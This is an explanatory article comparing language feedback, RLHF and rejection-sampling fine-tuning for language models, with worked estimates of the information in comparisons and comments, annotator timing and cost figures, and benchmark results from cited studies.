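# Language feedback versus reinforcement learning from human feedback: data efficiency and the fragility of learned rewards

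## What are the three ways of training a language model on human judgements?

A language model is a computer program that generates text one small piece at a time. Developers build it in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus, most of it from the web. In post-training, developers change the model's behaviour so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Much of post-training relies on the judgements of people who read the model's output.

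Developers can train a language model on human judgements in three ways. People can pick out outputs they think are good, and the developers train the model to imitate those outputs. People can choose between pairs of outputs, and the developers train a second model to predict the choices, then use it to score the first model's outputs during training. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People can also write down what is wrong with an output and how to improve it, which is language feedback. Since 2022 several research groups have argued that written comments are the better option, because they carry more information and can be used without a learned score. Whether they are right depends largely on how each method works.

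### Language models, fine-tuning and reward

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

So a pretrained language model is a probability distribution over texts, and generating text means sampling from it. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to make the corpus as probable as possible. (Engineers work with the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum, so the usual name for this is maximising the log-likelihood.)

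A model that predicts text well is not yet very useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, before any post-training. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem an objective mismatch. Pretraining teaches a model the statistics of language, while the user wants, say, a funny reply. Nobody can write a formula for "funny" to optimise, so training has to use human judgement instead.

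Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to train a language model on human judgements. The developers collect prompts with target outputs and continue maximising log-likelihood, now on the targets alone. Suppose a target has four tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so the whole output has a probability of 0.01. If training raises the second token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the output becomes four times as likely. The targets specify what to write, token by token, but the model learns what to avoid only indirectly, because raising the probability of one text lowers the total probability of the others.

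Reinforcement learning replaces the target text with a score. The policy is the language model being trained, seen as a distribution over outputs for a given prompt. A rollout is one output sampled from the policy. The reward is a number that rates the rollout, usually a single number for the entire output in the case of language models. Training makes high-reward rollouts more likely and low-reward rollouts less likely.

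Since the reward is only a stand-in for what people want, pushing too hard on it does damage (the name for this is over-optimisation). Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. In Lambert's notation, somewhat simplified, the policy π maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and β sets how much that movement costs. If the starting model gives two possible summaries even odds and the trained one splits them 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Had nothing changed, it would be zero.

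Best-of-n sampling also uses a score, but without any further training. The model generates n outputs, a scorer rates them all, and the user gets only the top one, so every answer takes extra computation. Fine-tuning the model on the top-rated outputs afterwards gives a hybrid, in which the model imitates outputs picked by a learned scorer rather than a person.

### One forum post, three records

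Researchers have often compared these methods on summaries of forum posts, and several took Reddit posts from the dataset used in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). That paper's experiments followed the full RLHF sequence: supervised fine-tuning, a reward model fitted to human choices between summaries, then reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos et al., 2022) includes ten random examples from the same kind of data, one of which makes a good test case. A woman suspects that her boyfriend lied about visiting an old flame early in their relationship, and he has lied to her before. She has already asked him about it, when they were both drunk, and he denied it. She wants to know whether to bring it up again. The model's summary reduced this to whether she should ask her "committed" boyfriend if he had lied,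 and left out the main point, that she had already asked him once.

Under imitation, the developers sample several summaries of the post, and a person picks one that mentions the earlier denial or writes one from scratch. The developers add the post and the good summary to the training set, but not the faulty summary or any record of what was wrong with it.

Under RLHF, a person sees the faulty summary A next to a summary B that mentions the denial, and marks B as better. Both summaries stay in the data this time, but the judgement is only one bit, so the entry would look the same if the person had preferred B for its grammar. The reward model has to infer from this choice and thousands of others which differences between summaries people care about.

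With language feedback, a person writes down what is wrong with the model's output. Here, one of the paper's authors asked for five changes to a summary, including dropping the word "committed" and mentioning the denial and the earlier lies. A language model then used the comment to rewrite the summary, and included both the denial and the lies. A rewrite made without the comment kept "committed" and added only that the woman was torn. This is a single example, but it shows the kind of information a comment can supply that a bare request to improve the summary does not.

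The three records rest on different assumptions. Chaudhari and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning as behaviourist, since the model copies good behaviour without anyone stating what makes it good. RLHF is meant to recover the goal behind people's choices, which assumes that a numerical score can represent the goal and that a neural network can approximate that score. Written comments require neither assumption, at least until someone needs to check whether the model has followed them. They do require a model that can understand them and act on them, and in 2022 only the largest models could.

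*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) later collected all three kinds of judgement for a training set of 5,000 Reddit posts. For each post, the same paid annotator chose between two model-written summaries, commented on a third, and wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. The match is close but imperfect, because the comment concerned a different summary from the two being compared, and the instructions limited it to the single most important shortcoming. The 2022 comment above listed five changes, so how much a comment contains depends heavily on what the annotator is told to write.

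Developers mostly use more than one method. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert summarises post-training as supervised fine-tuning, then preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether, for instance, a mathematics answer is correct. Leading models go through many rounds of such training. Lambert's summary has no separate stage for written feedback.

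### The argument for written comments

The dispute began with two papers that criticised the existing methods and offered a new one. In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues objected that a comparison "provides little information per evaluation about human preferences" and that a comment provides more.

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, criticised both older methods. They argued that training on hand-picked outputs wastes data, because it discards everything the annotators disliked, and that a model trained only on good outputs may not learn to recognise and correct bad ones. RLHF uses all the judgements, but its reward function, which developers must learn from data, may be wrong, and the optimisation is hard to get right. Chain of Hindsight instead trains the model on sequences that pair outputs with judgements of them.

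These claims are all plausible, but the two papers used them mainly as motivation. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers did not train a model on comparisons themselves. They compared their model with GPT-3, its instruction-following version InstructGPT, and a GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. The experiments therefore could not show that training on comments works better than training on comparisons. The 2023 follow-up added a reward model fitted to comparisons, and Liu and colleagues compared their method with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so these later experiments did test the claims to some extent.

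Measuring information "per evaluation" counts a click and a paragraph as one evaluation each, although the paragraph takes longer to write. If a comment held ten times as much information as a comparison but took twenty times as long, it would provide half as much information per minute of the evaluator's time.

Chaudhari and colleagues give a reason to think learned rewards are imperfect. People can judge only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts and outputs. Many different reward functions fit those judgements equally well, and nearly all of them misjudge some of the other prompts or outputs. This problem affects learned scorers in general, though, and a method built on language feedback may well include one. The procedure of Scheurer and colleagues, for example, uses a model to pick the best of several rewritten summaries.

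Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, objecting that reinforcement learning typically gets a single bit from each rollout. They describe text feedback as richer than a scalar reward and say it takes less work to provide than a complete demonstration. Their concern is with rollouts, which use computing time, whereas the 2022 concern was with human evaluations, and a method could easily be efficient with one but not the other. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) raises the more practical difficulty that somebody usually has to design a reward function or a detailed rubric to turn judgements into numbers before reinforcement learning can favour good responses over bad ones.

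### Four things that pass as language feedback

"Language feedback" covers more than comments written by people. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes feedback from a person, from the model itself, or from another model or tool. Its list of early successes even includes a small model that outperformed GPT-3 after training on "verbal preference judgments". That model was a version of InstructGPT, the standard example of RLHF on comparisons. The survey sorts methods by when the feedback takes effect, which is reasonable for a survey of techniques. For the question of human effort, the source of the words matters more, and there are four sources to distinguish.

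The first papers dealt with free-form comments written by people, and even these vary. In the 2022 experiments of Scheurer and colleagues, two of the paper's authors wrote the comments, which tended to describe what the improved summary should contain. The annotators hired in 2023 wrote more varied comments. With these, the earlier method of choosing the rewrite whose text most resembled the comment did no better than choosing at random (it won 48.3% of the time, give or take 3 points). Scheurer and colleagues attribute this to the greater diversity of the comments. Results from comments by expert authors may not apply to comments by other people.

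Once a critic model exists, its critiques take no human time. Song and colleagues motivate their work with the criticism that users and annotators already give, but the critiques in their training loop come from a model acting as judge. Their results are therefore much better evidence of what a model can learn from written critiques than of how useful an hour of human commenting is. Model critiques may also be poor, since Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model it criticises. If the model that wrote the summary missed that the woman had already asked, a critic built from the same model may well miss it too.

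Programs also produce text about failures, such as compiler errors, unit test results and traces of what code did before it crashed. These messages are more reliable than opinions, although a model can still misread the cause of an error. They are available only for work that a program can check, which excludes judgements such as whether a summary misses the main point. Song and colleagues note that a model can often rerun its code and read the errors while serving a user, whereas human comments are mostly unavailable by then, so the model must learn from them through changes to its weights during training.

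Another way is to train on template sentences made from ratings, as Liu and colleagues did. Their program took existing human preferences and inserted the outputs into set phrases such as "A good summary" and "a worse summary". They acknowledged that open-ended human comments would work in principle, but used templates for the study. These sentences convey only the original preference, even though they look like language feedback. In the running example, they would mark one summary as good and the other as worse without mentioning the denial. If a model learns more from such sentences than from RLHF on the same preferences, the improvement comes from the training method, because the templates add no information to the human judgements.

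## How much does a comparison, a score or a written comment tell the model, and what does it cost?

Data efficiency is improvement per unit of some resource, so a claim that comments are more efficient than comparisons must specify the resource. Training on human judgements uses at least five: labels (a label is one recorded judgement of any kind), annotators' time, expert hours, rollouts and computing power. Expert hours should be counted separately because fewer people can judge code or chemistry than can judge a summary of a forum post.

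Methods often reduce the need for one resource by using more of another. In the experiments of Song and colleagues, a model with 235 billion parameters wrote critiques for a learner with 8 billion. This required no human labels, but a single prompt could require a first attempt, a critique from the much larger model and a second attempt. Best-of-n sampling needs less training but more computation for every answer.

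*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, on ten simulated control tasks such as walking and motorway driving. Each kind got 10,000 items, and descriptive feedback generally did best. Each "description" was a number attached to a cluster of similar situations, and a program computed it by averaging the true reward over the cluster. A person would have to estimate that average, and nobody knows how long it would take. The experiment therefore measured the value of feedback per item, but not per hour of human work.

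### The information in a comparison or a score

Information theory measures the information in a message by how much uncertainty it removes. One bit answers a question with two equally likely answers, so a comparison between two outputs carries at most one bit. It carries less if the answer was predictable or if the annotator might be wrong.

The 2023 summarisation dataset of Scheurer and colleagues gives an idea of how much less. To check their annotators, they had 17 of them label the same ten posts, and any two annotators agreed 70% of the time on average. Suppose that each annotator picks the better summary with probability p and that their errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

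p² + (1 − p)² = 0.70

This gives p ≈ 0.82. After hearing from someone who is right 82% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.82 × log₂ 0.82 − 0.18 × log₂ 0.18 ≈ 0.69 bits

so the comparison carried about 0.31 bits, and it takes roughly three of them to make up one bit.

The annotators also agreed with the researchers 81% of the time, which fits an accuracy of 82% if the researchers were nearly always right. But ten posts is a small sample, and the estimate is sensitive to the agreement rate. Agreement of 60% between annotators would imply 0.15 bits, and 80% would imply 0.49. The independence assumption is also doubtful. If 40% of pairs had an obvious winner and the rest were toss-ups, annotators would again agree 70% of the time, but the average would be 0.4 bits, all from the obvious pairs. If annotators share a bias, such as a preference for longer summaries, their agreement overstates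 how much they know about quality.

A score has more possible values than a comparison, so it can carry more information. A rating from one to five could carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, if every value were equally likely and raters never erred. Real raters often disagree. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of rated responses from the chip company Nvidia, started with low agreement between annotators. It used up to five annotators per response, kept the three who agreed most and had people review every annotation at least twice. Agreement on helpfulness then reached 0.706 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

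Raising agreement this way reduces the information gained from the same number of labels. If each annotator is right 82% of the time, as above, a majority vote of three is right 91% of the time and carries 0.57 bits. The same three people would provide 0.93 bits in total if each labelled a different pair.

Developers may also discard some of the information they paid for. *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in a textbook on post-training, describes early work at Anthropic that collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a binary choice to train the reward model.

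A count of bits doesn't measure their relevance. Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on 5,000 of their own comparisons, and it predicted unseen choices by their annotators 73.4% of the time. The same kind of model trained on 90,000 comparisons from the 2020 summarisation dataset was right only 68.6% of the time, although it had eighteen times as many labels and both datasets consist of judgements on summaries of Reddit posts.

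### Why a comment has no matching figure

Comments in the 2023 dataset averaged 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a sequence of that length could in principle carry 312 bits, a thousand times as much as a comparison. This figure is useless, because most of the capacity goes on wording. "The summary omits the denial" and "you left out that he denied it" are different sequences with the same content. The quantity that matters is

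uncertainty about which outputs are good, before reading − the same uncertainty, after reading

and it depends on the reader as well as the comment. If the model would have fixed the fault anyway, the comment adds little. When Scheurer and colleagues had a model rewrite summaries without seeing the comments, the rewrites still fixed the main point of the comment 31% of the time, against 50% with the comment in view. If the model cannot follow the comment, it learns nothing. Told to remove particular words from a sentence, the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the one with 6.7 billion managed 8.2%.

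There is also no error rate to indicate how far to trust a comment, since two annotators who point out different faults may both be right. Scheurer and colleagues measured agreement on the comparisons, but checked the quality of the comments by reading them.

The annotators filed each comment under a category: 77% concerned coverage (whether the summary included the important information), 16% accuracy, 5% coherence and 2% something else. Learning the category therefore removes about 1.04 bits of uncertainty about what kind of fault a summary has, before any allowance for misfiling. This can't be compared directly with the figure for learning which of two summaries is better, because they measure different things. It does suggest that comments may soon stop teaching the model much that is general. After a few hundred complaints about coverage, a model has presumably learned to include more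 of the important facts, and the next comment mostly adds which fact one particular summary left out.

### Pass-or-fail rewards when success is rare

The case that Song and colleagues analyse is a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a policy that succeeds with probability ε. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each rollout pushes the model's parameters in the direction that would make that rollout more likely, multiplied by the reward. Failed rollouts are multiplied by zero. The average push is then proportional to ε, while its random variation from rollout to rollout is proportional to √ε, so the ratio of signal to noise is at most about √ε. Averaging over n rollouts improves the ratio by a factor of √n. To bring it up to about 1, and so estimate even one component of the gradient (the direction of improvement), training needs

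n ≈ 1/ε rollouts.

Before training, the learner in their experiments solved 5.8% of one set of logic puzzles, so it would need about 17 rollouts on average to get one success. On another task, Binary Matrix, it succeeded 0.1% of the time, so it would need about 1,000. Even 1,000 rollouts would have a 37% chance of containing no success. At that success rate, a pass-or-fail result carries about 0.011 bits on average, far below the one-bit maximum.

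The second problem Song and colleagues identify is that even successful rollouts may update the model in only a few directions and contribute almost nothing to other useful changes. Failed rollouts receive critiques too, and if the model trains to predict a critique's text, every token provides a signal, including in directions that the reward misses.

The proof assumes that all rollouts come from the fixed starting policy, which is roughly true early in training. It also assumes that the policy has a simplified form (log-linear in a learned representation) and that the critiques are varied enough to cover the directions that the reward misses. The result depends heavily on this last assumption. Song and colleagues call the setting "rather idealized". In real training, the success rate rises and rollouts become more informative. Reward-only training did raise the success rate on Binary Matrix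 from 0.1% to 12.5%.

The bound also barely applies to human comparisons. An annotator who sees two bad answers can still choose the less bad one, and Lambert notes that a model can learn from such a pair. A reward model likewise gives every rollout a graded score. So the sparse-reward argument supports critiques over pass-or-fail checks on hard problems, but a case against RLHF needs a different argument.

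### What theory proves about language feedback

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general treatment. In its model, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and reads feedback on it. Each action also earns a reward, which the agent never sees. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses about the problem. Each hypothesis is a text that fully determines the rewards and the feedback, and the agent discards those that the feedback contradicts.

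This works under three assumptions. The first two are that the agent can work out which actions a given hypothesis would reward, and can check whether a piece of feedback is consistent with that hypothesis. The third is that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any other. The feedback may contain random mistakes, but a critic that regularly approves the same wrong step would violate this assumption.

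Xu and colleagues then define a measure of difficulty, the transfer eluder dimension. Roughly, it is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's reward could still surprise an agent that had read the feedback on all the earlier ones. In their main example, the agent must find a hidden solution of L steps, with S options for each step. The table gives the measure's order of magnitude for four kinds of feedback, both in general and for five steps with ten options each. The last column is a separate calculation of the information in the feedback on a random first attempt, assuming all 100,000 possible solutions are equally likely beforehand.

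| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty | Five steps, ten options | Information from the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | S^L | 100,000 | 0.0002 bits |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 50 | 0.5 bits |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 | 3.7 bits |
| The whole solution | constant | constant | 16.6 bits |

With pass-or-fail feedback, the agent can only try one combination after another. Once it knows where the first mistake is, it can solve the steps one at a time, trying up to ten options for each. A single digit is enough to give the position of the mistake, yet knowing that position accounts for the whole drop from exponential to manageable difficulty. A correction also removes the search within each step. So the benefit depends much more on what the feedback identifies than on how many words it uses.

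More generally, Xu and colleagues show that if the feedback always distinguishes hypotheses that differ in their rewards, learning from it is no harder by this measure than learning from the rewards themselves. They also give an algorithm whose regret, the total reward it loses compared with always acting optimally, grows no faster than about T^(3/4) over T attempts for a problem of fixed difficulty, so its average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero.

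These results guarantee that an agent can do at least this well, but they do not rule out its doing better. Some problems have infinite difficulty by this measure and are still trivial, for instance when the feedback names the best action. The theory also covers only agents that read feedback and try again, whereas most of the training methods try to change a model's weights so that it does better on new prompts without seeing feedback.

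### What people's time costs

For each post in the 2023 dataset, annotators provided a comparison, a comment and an ideal summary. They also assigned the comment to a category and said whether the summary had any other important shortcoming. The instructions asked them to keep comments as short and simple as possible. Scheurer and colleagues selected 31 annotators through Surge AI and spent $40,000 on the dataset and their human evaluations together, so the 5,000 training posts cost an average of at most $8 each.

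They also timed the three main jobs on a smaller set of posts. The last column below extends those averages to the training set.

| Job | Average time | Hours for 5,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two summaries | 61.5 seconds | 85 |
| Writing a comment | 182.5 seconds | 253 |
| Writing an ideal summary | 195.5 seconds | 272 |

A comment took three times as long as a comparison. If a comparison carries 0.31 bits, a comment needs to provide only about 0.92 usable bits to match it per minute of the annotator's time. A comment that reliably identifies which of two equally likely faults a summary has provides one bit. On these figures, the case for comments therefore holds per minute as well as per evaluation, provided the model can use the information in them.

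Writing a comment took only 7% less time than writing an ideal summary, so the common argument that critiques are much quicker to write than demonstrations for the model to imitate fails for this task. It probably holds better for long outputs such as programs, where pointing out a mistake takes far less work than rewriting the program.

The timings are rough. The averages leave out anything under 20 seconds or over seven minutes, which removes quick clicks as well as breaks. The annotator had also already read the post before writing the comment, so a comment collected alone would probably take longer.

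Later datasets are much bigger and require more work from annotators. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected comments of 50 to 250 words each on 81,642 model responses. This took more than 7,000 annotators, with three to five for each task. More than half the data came from specialists, such as people with science degrees, software engineers and speakers of particular languages. A separate group of annotators then edited 14,461 of the responses to follow the comments. At first many editors ignored the comments and made the changes they thought best, and some of the work had to be redone.

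Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected 40,476 comparisons for the same pool of prompts and responses, on a six-step scale and each with a justification of 10 to 50 words. Agreement was very high (0.89, where 1 is perfect), but they calculated it after removing outlying annotations and the pairs that caused the most disagreement. The 0.89 therefore cannot replace the 70% in the calculation above, which describes annotators before such filtering.

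The value of comments in *HelpSteer3* seems to depend on how hard the task is. Wang and colleagues trained one model to edit responses using comments and another to edit without them. The comments came from a third model trained to imitate the annotators. On a benchmark of difficult prompts, editing with comments scored 86.4, editing without them scored 84.5, and leaving the responses unedited scored 85.0. On a benchmark of easy prompts, editing with comments scored lower than editing without them, at 64.4 against 67.4. These gaps are not large relative to the margins of error, but the pattern makes sense, since comments are less useful when a model can find the faults without them.

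Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for preference data costs about $500,000, with delivery over about six weeks, and expects buyers to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. Comparisons also become less useful as models change, because they work best when the outputs come from the model in training or a closely related one. Developers can reuse human-written target outputs more freely. Comments presumably lose value as comparisons do, since a new model may no longer make the mistakes that the old comments describe.

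Comments that users write in their own chats would cost nothing to commission. Song and colleagues call such feedback abundant, but give no figures for how often users explain what is wrong. *HelpSteer3* took its prompts from chats that users had shared, but still paid people to write the comments. The feedback that companies visibly collect from users is simpler, either a thumb up or down or a choice between two responses. Lambert reproduces one such choice from ChatGPT in which the two responses were nearly the same, so OpenAI could have learned very little from the click. Users may also favour answers that flatter them, and Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the replies.

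## What is lost by training only on the outputs people preferred?

Developers who train a model only on the outputs people preferred can repeat the process in a loop:

1. The model samples several outputs for each prompt.
2. A person, a reward model or a checking program picks the good ones.
3. The developers fine-tune the model on those.
4. The updated model samples new outputs, and the loop starts again.

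The third step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model wrote the targets itself. If D is the set of prompts x with their kept outputs y, training maximises

Σ log π(y | x), summed over D.

The usual name for this is rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

OpenAI used a version in which people chose the outputs. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced its InstructGPT models, OpenAI presented RLHF as the core technique but added in a footnote that the versions available to customers came from a "similar but slightly different training method". *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces part of a model index that OpenAI published later. According to the index, text-davinci-002 came from supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out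 of 7. OpenAI called this method FeedME, which Scheurer and colleagues expand as "Feedback Made Easy". The successor to text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, did use reinforcement learning with a reward model.

Anyone who treated text-davinci-002 as an example of RLHF was therefore studying supervised fine-tuning. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, note that learning this led some people to question how much reinforcement learning mattered, because text-davinci-002 already worked so well.

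Other versions select the outputs automatically. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model to keep the best of K outputs for each prompt, and repeated the process until the reward stopped rising. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) describes two related methods. ReST alternates between sampling from the current model and training on the samples, and its successor, ReST-EM, filters the samples with a pass-or-fail check.

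### One output kept out of eight

Suppose a model writes eight summaries of the post about the boyfriend, and a person keeps the one that mentions his earlier denial. The loss for this post is −log π(kept summary | post), and the other seven summaries don't appear in it.

Evaluating the seven rejected summaries helped the person decide which one to keep, and picking one of eight equally likely candidates can supply up to 3 bits of information. But the model would get exactly the same update if the seven had been near misses or gibberish, or if the person had written the good summary without seeing any others. FeedME's threshold has the same effect because it excludes samples rated 6 along with samples rated 1.

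For short texts, picking the best output may not take less time than writing one. At the pace of the annotators Scheurer and colleagues timed, finding the best of eight summaries through seven comparisons would take about seven minutes, while writing an ideal summary took just over three. Seven minutes is probably too high, because annotators would not need to reread the post for each comparison, but it is still unclear whether picking would be faster.

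Keeping only the top output is also an extreme choice. In Scheurer and colleagues' derivation, each output gets a weight proportional to exp(k × reward). If two outputs have rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, the better one gets 2.7 times the weight of the other when k is 10, and 22,000 times the weight when k is 100. As k grows without limit, only the best output counts. A smaller k would preserve more of the ranking, but every weight would still be positive, so the model would imitate the worst output a little instead of learning to avoid it.

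Keeping every output that a checking program marks correct causes a different problem, because the training set fills up with examples of what the model can already do. Chaudhry sampled 192 answers to each of 100 counting puzzles. The 34 puzzles that the model had initially solved at most once in eight attempts supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept for training, and five of the 100 puzzles supplied none.

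### A policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning looks like an alternative to reinforcement learning, but it is really a simple case of it. The basic policy gradient is the average, over sampled outputs, of

reward × ∇ log π(y | x)

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in parameters that would make output y more likely. If kept outputs get a reward of 1 and discarded ones get 0, this is the gradient of the fine-tuning objective above, up to a constant. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, accordingly describe RAFT as arguably the most basic reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. A bad output contributes zero, so training never pushes it down directly.

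Most reinforcement learning methods subtract a baseline from the reward, so that below-average outputs get negative weights. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard algorithm for problems with checkable answers, samples a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. If one of eight outputs earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful output gets a weight of about 2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38, so all eight affect the update.

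Subtracting a constant baseline from every reward does not change the average update over fresh samples. Probabilities sum to one, so equal pushes to make each sampled output more likely cancel out on average. The baseline mainly reduces noise. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, does change how much each prompt counts.

The cancellation requires samples from the model being updated. If developers sample once and train for several passes on the same kept outputs, the model moves away from the distribution that produced them, and there are no new samples to show the mistakes it has started to make. So discarding the failures should matter less when developers resample often.

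### Stability, memory and drift

Dong and colleagues make a practical case for the method. Supervised fine-tuning is more stable than PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm then standard in RLHF, and has fewer settings to tune. Sampling and training happen separately, so a developer needs to load only one model at a time, while PPO typically needs four. The method uses only the ranking of the scores, so scores that are all too high do no harm. Developers can also read the kept outputs before training on them, and may notice if the reward model has started giving high scores to something strange. If people pick the outputs instead, there is no reward model to go wrong, but every new round takes more of their time.

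Another argument is that the model cannot drift far from where it started. Picking the best of eight samples makes any output at most eight times as likely as before, so if the model learned the new distribution perfectly, its KL divergence from the old one would be at most ln 8, or about 2.1.

But that limit applies to each round separately, so three rounds could make an output up to 512 times as likely. Heavy training on a small set of outputs can also overshoot the target distribution. When Xiong and colleagues compared an improved version of RAFT with GRPO, RAFT's KL divergence from the starting model rose faster early in training. Dong and colleagues offer an optional KL penalty, which suggests that the method does not always stay close to its starting model.

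### Unlikelihood training and quality labels

Unlikelihood training keeps the usual loss for good outputs and adds one that makes bad outputs less likely. If the model assigns probability p to a token in a bad output, the added loss is −log(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as p does. A cruder version reverses the sign of the ordinary loss on bad outputs. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an optional term of this kind, with an adjustable weight.

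Reversing the loss on rejected outputs, so that training makes them less likely, leaves the loss with no minimum. Cutting an output's probability from 0.01 to 0.005 reduces the loss by as much as cutting it from 0.5 to 0.25, so training can keep lowering the loss indefinitely while damaging everything else the model does. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *RIFT* that multiplying the loss by positive and negative rewards made training collapse for this reason. With a stabilised loss, their method consistently beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning on mathematics benchmarks, so the rejected outputs were useful once the loss was stable.

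Even when training is stable, it doesn't identify which tokens are at fault. The faulty summary in the running example is mostly good English. Apart from the word "committed", its main fault is an omission, which no token in the summary corresponds to. Lowering the probability of every token therefore teaches the model to avoid many good words. In their Chain of Hindsight experiments, Liu and colleagues found that adding unlikelihood to supervised fine-tuning made a dialogue model worse, and they concluded that it had hurt the model's ability to generate text.

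In conditional fine-tuning, developers put a label such as "good" or "bad" before each output and train on all eight, without training the model to make any of them less likely. When someone uses the model, the software supplies the "good" label. In the same experiments, this method did improve on plain supervised fine-tuning.

Training on all the outputs, each labeled good or bad, can fail if the model ignores the label, which barely raises the loss. With one good output in eight, the label carries only 0.54 bits, so knowing it can improve the model's predictions by at most that much over a whole summary, or about 0.01 bits per token for a summary of 48 tokens. If the model doesn't learn to use the label, it simply imitates a collection in which seven outputs out of eight are bad. Even if it does, conditioning on "good" only produces something typical of the outputs that people accepted,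 and nothing in the training pushes the model beyond that.

### What negative samples add at an equal budget

Xiong and colleagues tested how much wrong answers contribute when the model resamples throughout training. They used about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each round, the model gave four answers to each of 1,024 problems, and a program checked the answers. Their RAFT++ improves RAFT by correcting for changes in the model since it produced the samples and by limiting the size of the updates. Reinforce is the basic policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The scores are average accuracy over three benchmarks, in per cent.

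| Method | Treatment of wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Discarded | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Discarded | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | Pushed down | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | Pushed down relative to the group | 56.3 | 28.4 |

GRPO beat RAFT++ by only 0.2 points on one model and 0.8 on the other. Reinforce also used the wrong answers, yet it did worse than RAFT++ on both. Further tests on the LLaMA model linked much of Reinforce's poor performance to problems where all four answers were wrong. Reinforce makes all four less likely, with no correct answer to make more likely. GRPO skips these problems because its weights are zero whenever every answer in a group gets the same reward. Removing them improved Reinforce considerably.

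Training on wrong answers had a clearer effect on the variety of outputs. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its outputs soon became less varied, and its progress slowed after about 100 rounds. GRPO kept more variety and overtook it. Xiong and colleagues then loosened the limit on how much an update could raise a token's probability. This recovered some of the variety without using wrong answers, and improved RAFT++ in the later stages.

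Chaudhry found a much larger gap in a setting where the supervised method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, sampled only once. Both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the same 100 counting puzzles, with 19,200 rollouts each. The model scored 67.3% on new puzzles before training, only 69.6% after rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and 78.8% after GRPO. With 100 easy puzzles instead, GRPO led by 8.4 points. Poor tuning of the supervised method is unlikely to explain these gaps, because Chaudhry tried nine configurations of it for each set of puzzles and only one of GRPO.

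Most of GRPO's gain came from hard puzzles, where its accuracy after training on the mixed set was 58%, compared with 29% for the original model. No version of the supervised method that sampled once did noticeably better than the original model on these puzzles. This fits the shortage of hard puzzles among the kept answers, and Chaudhry acknowledges that limiting the number of answers kept per puzzle might have narrowed the gap.

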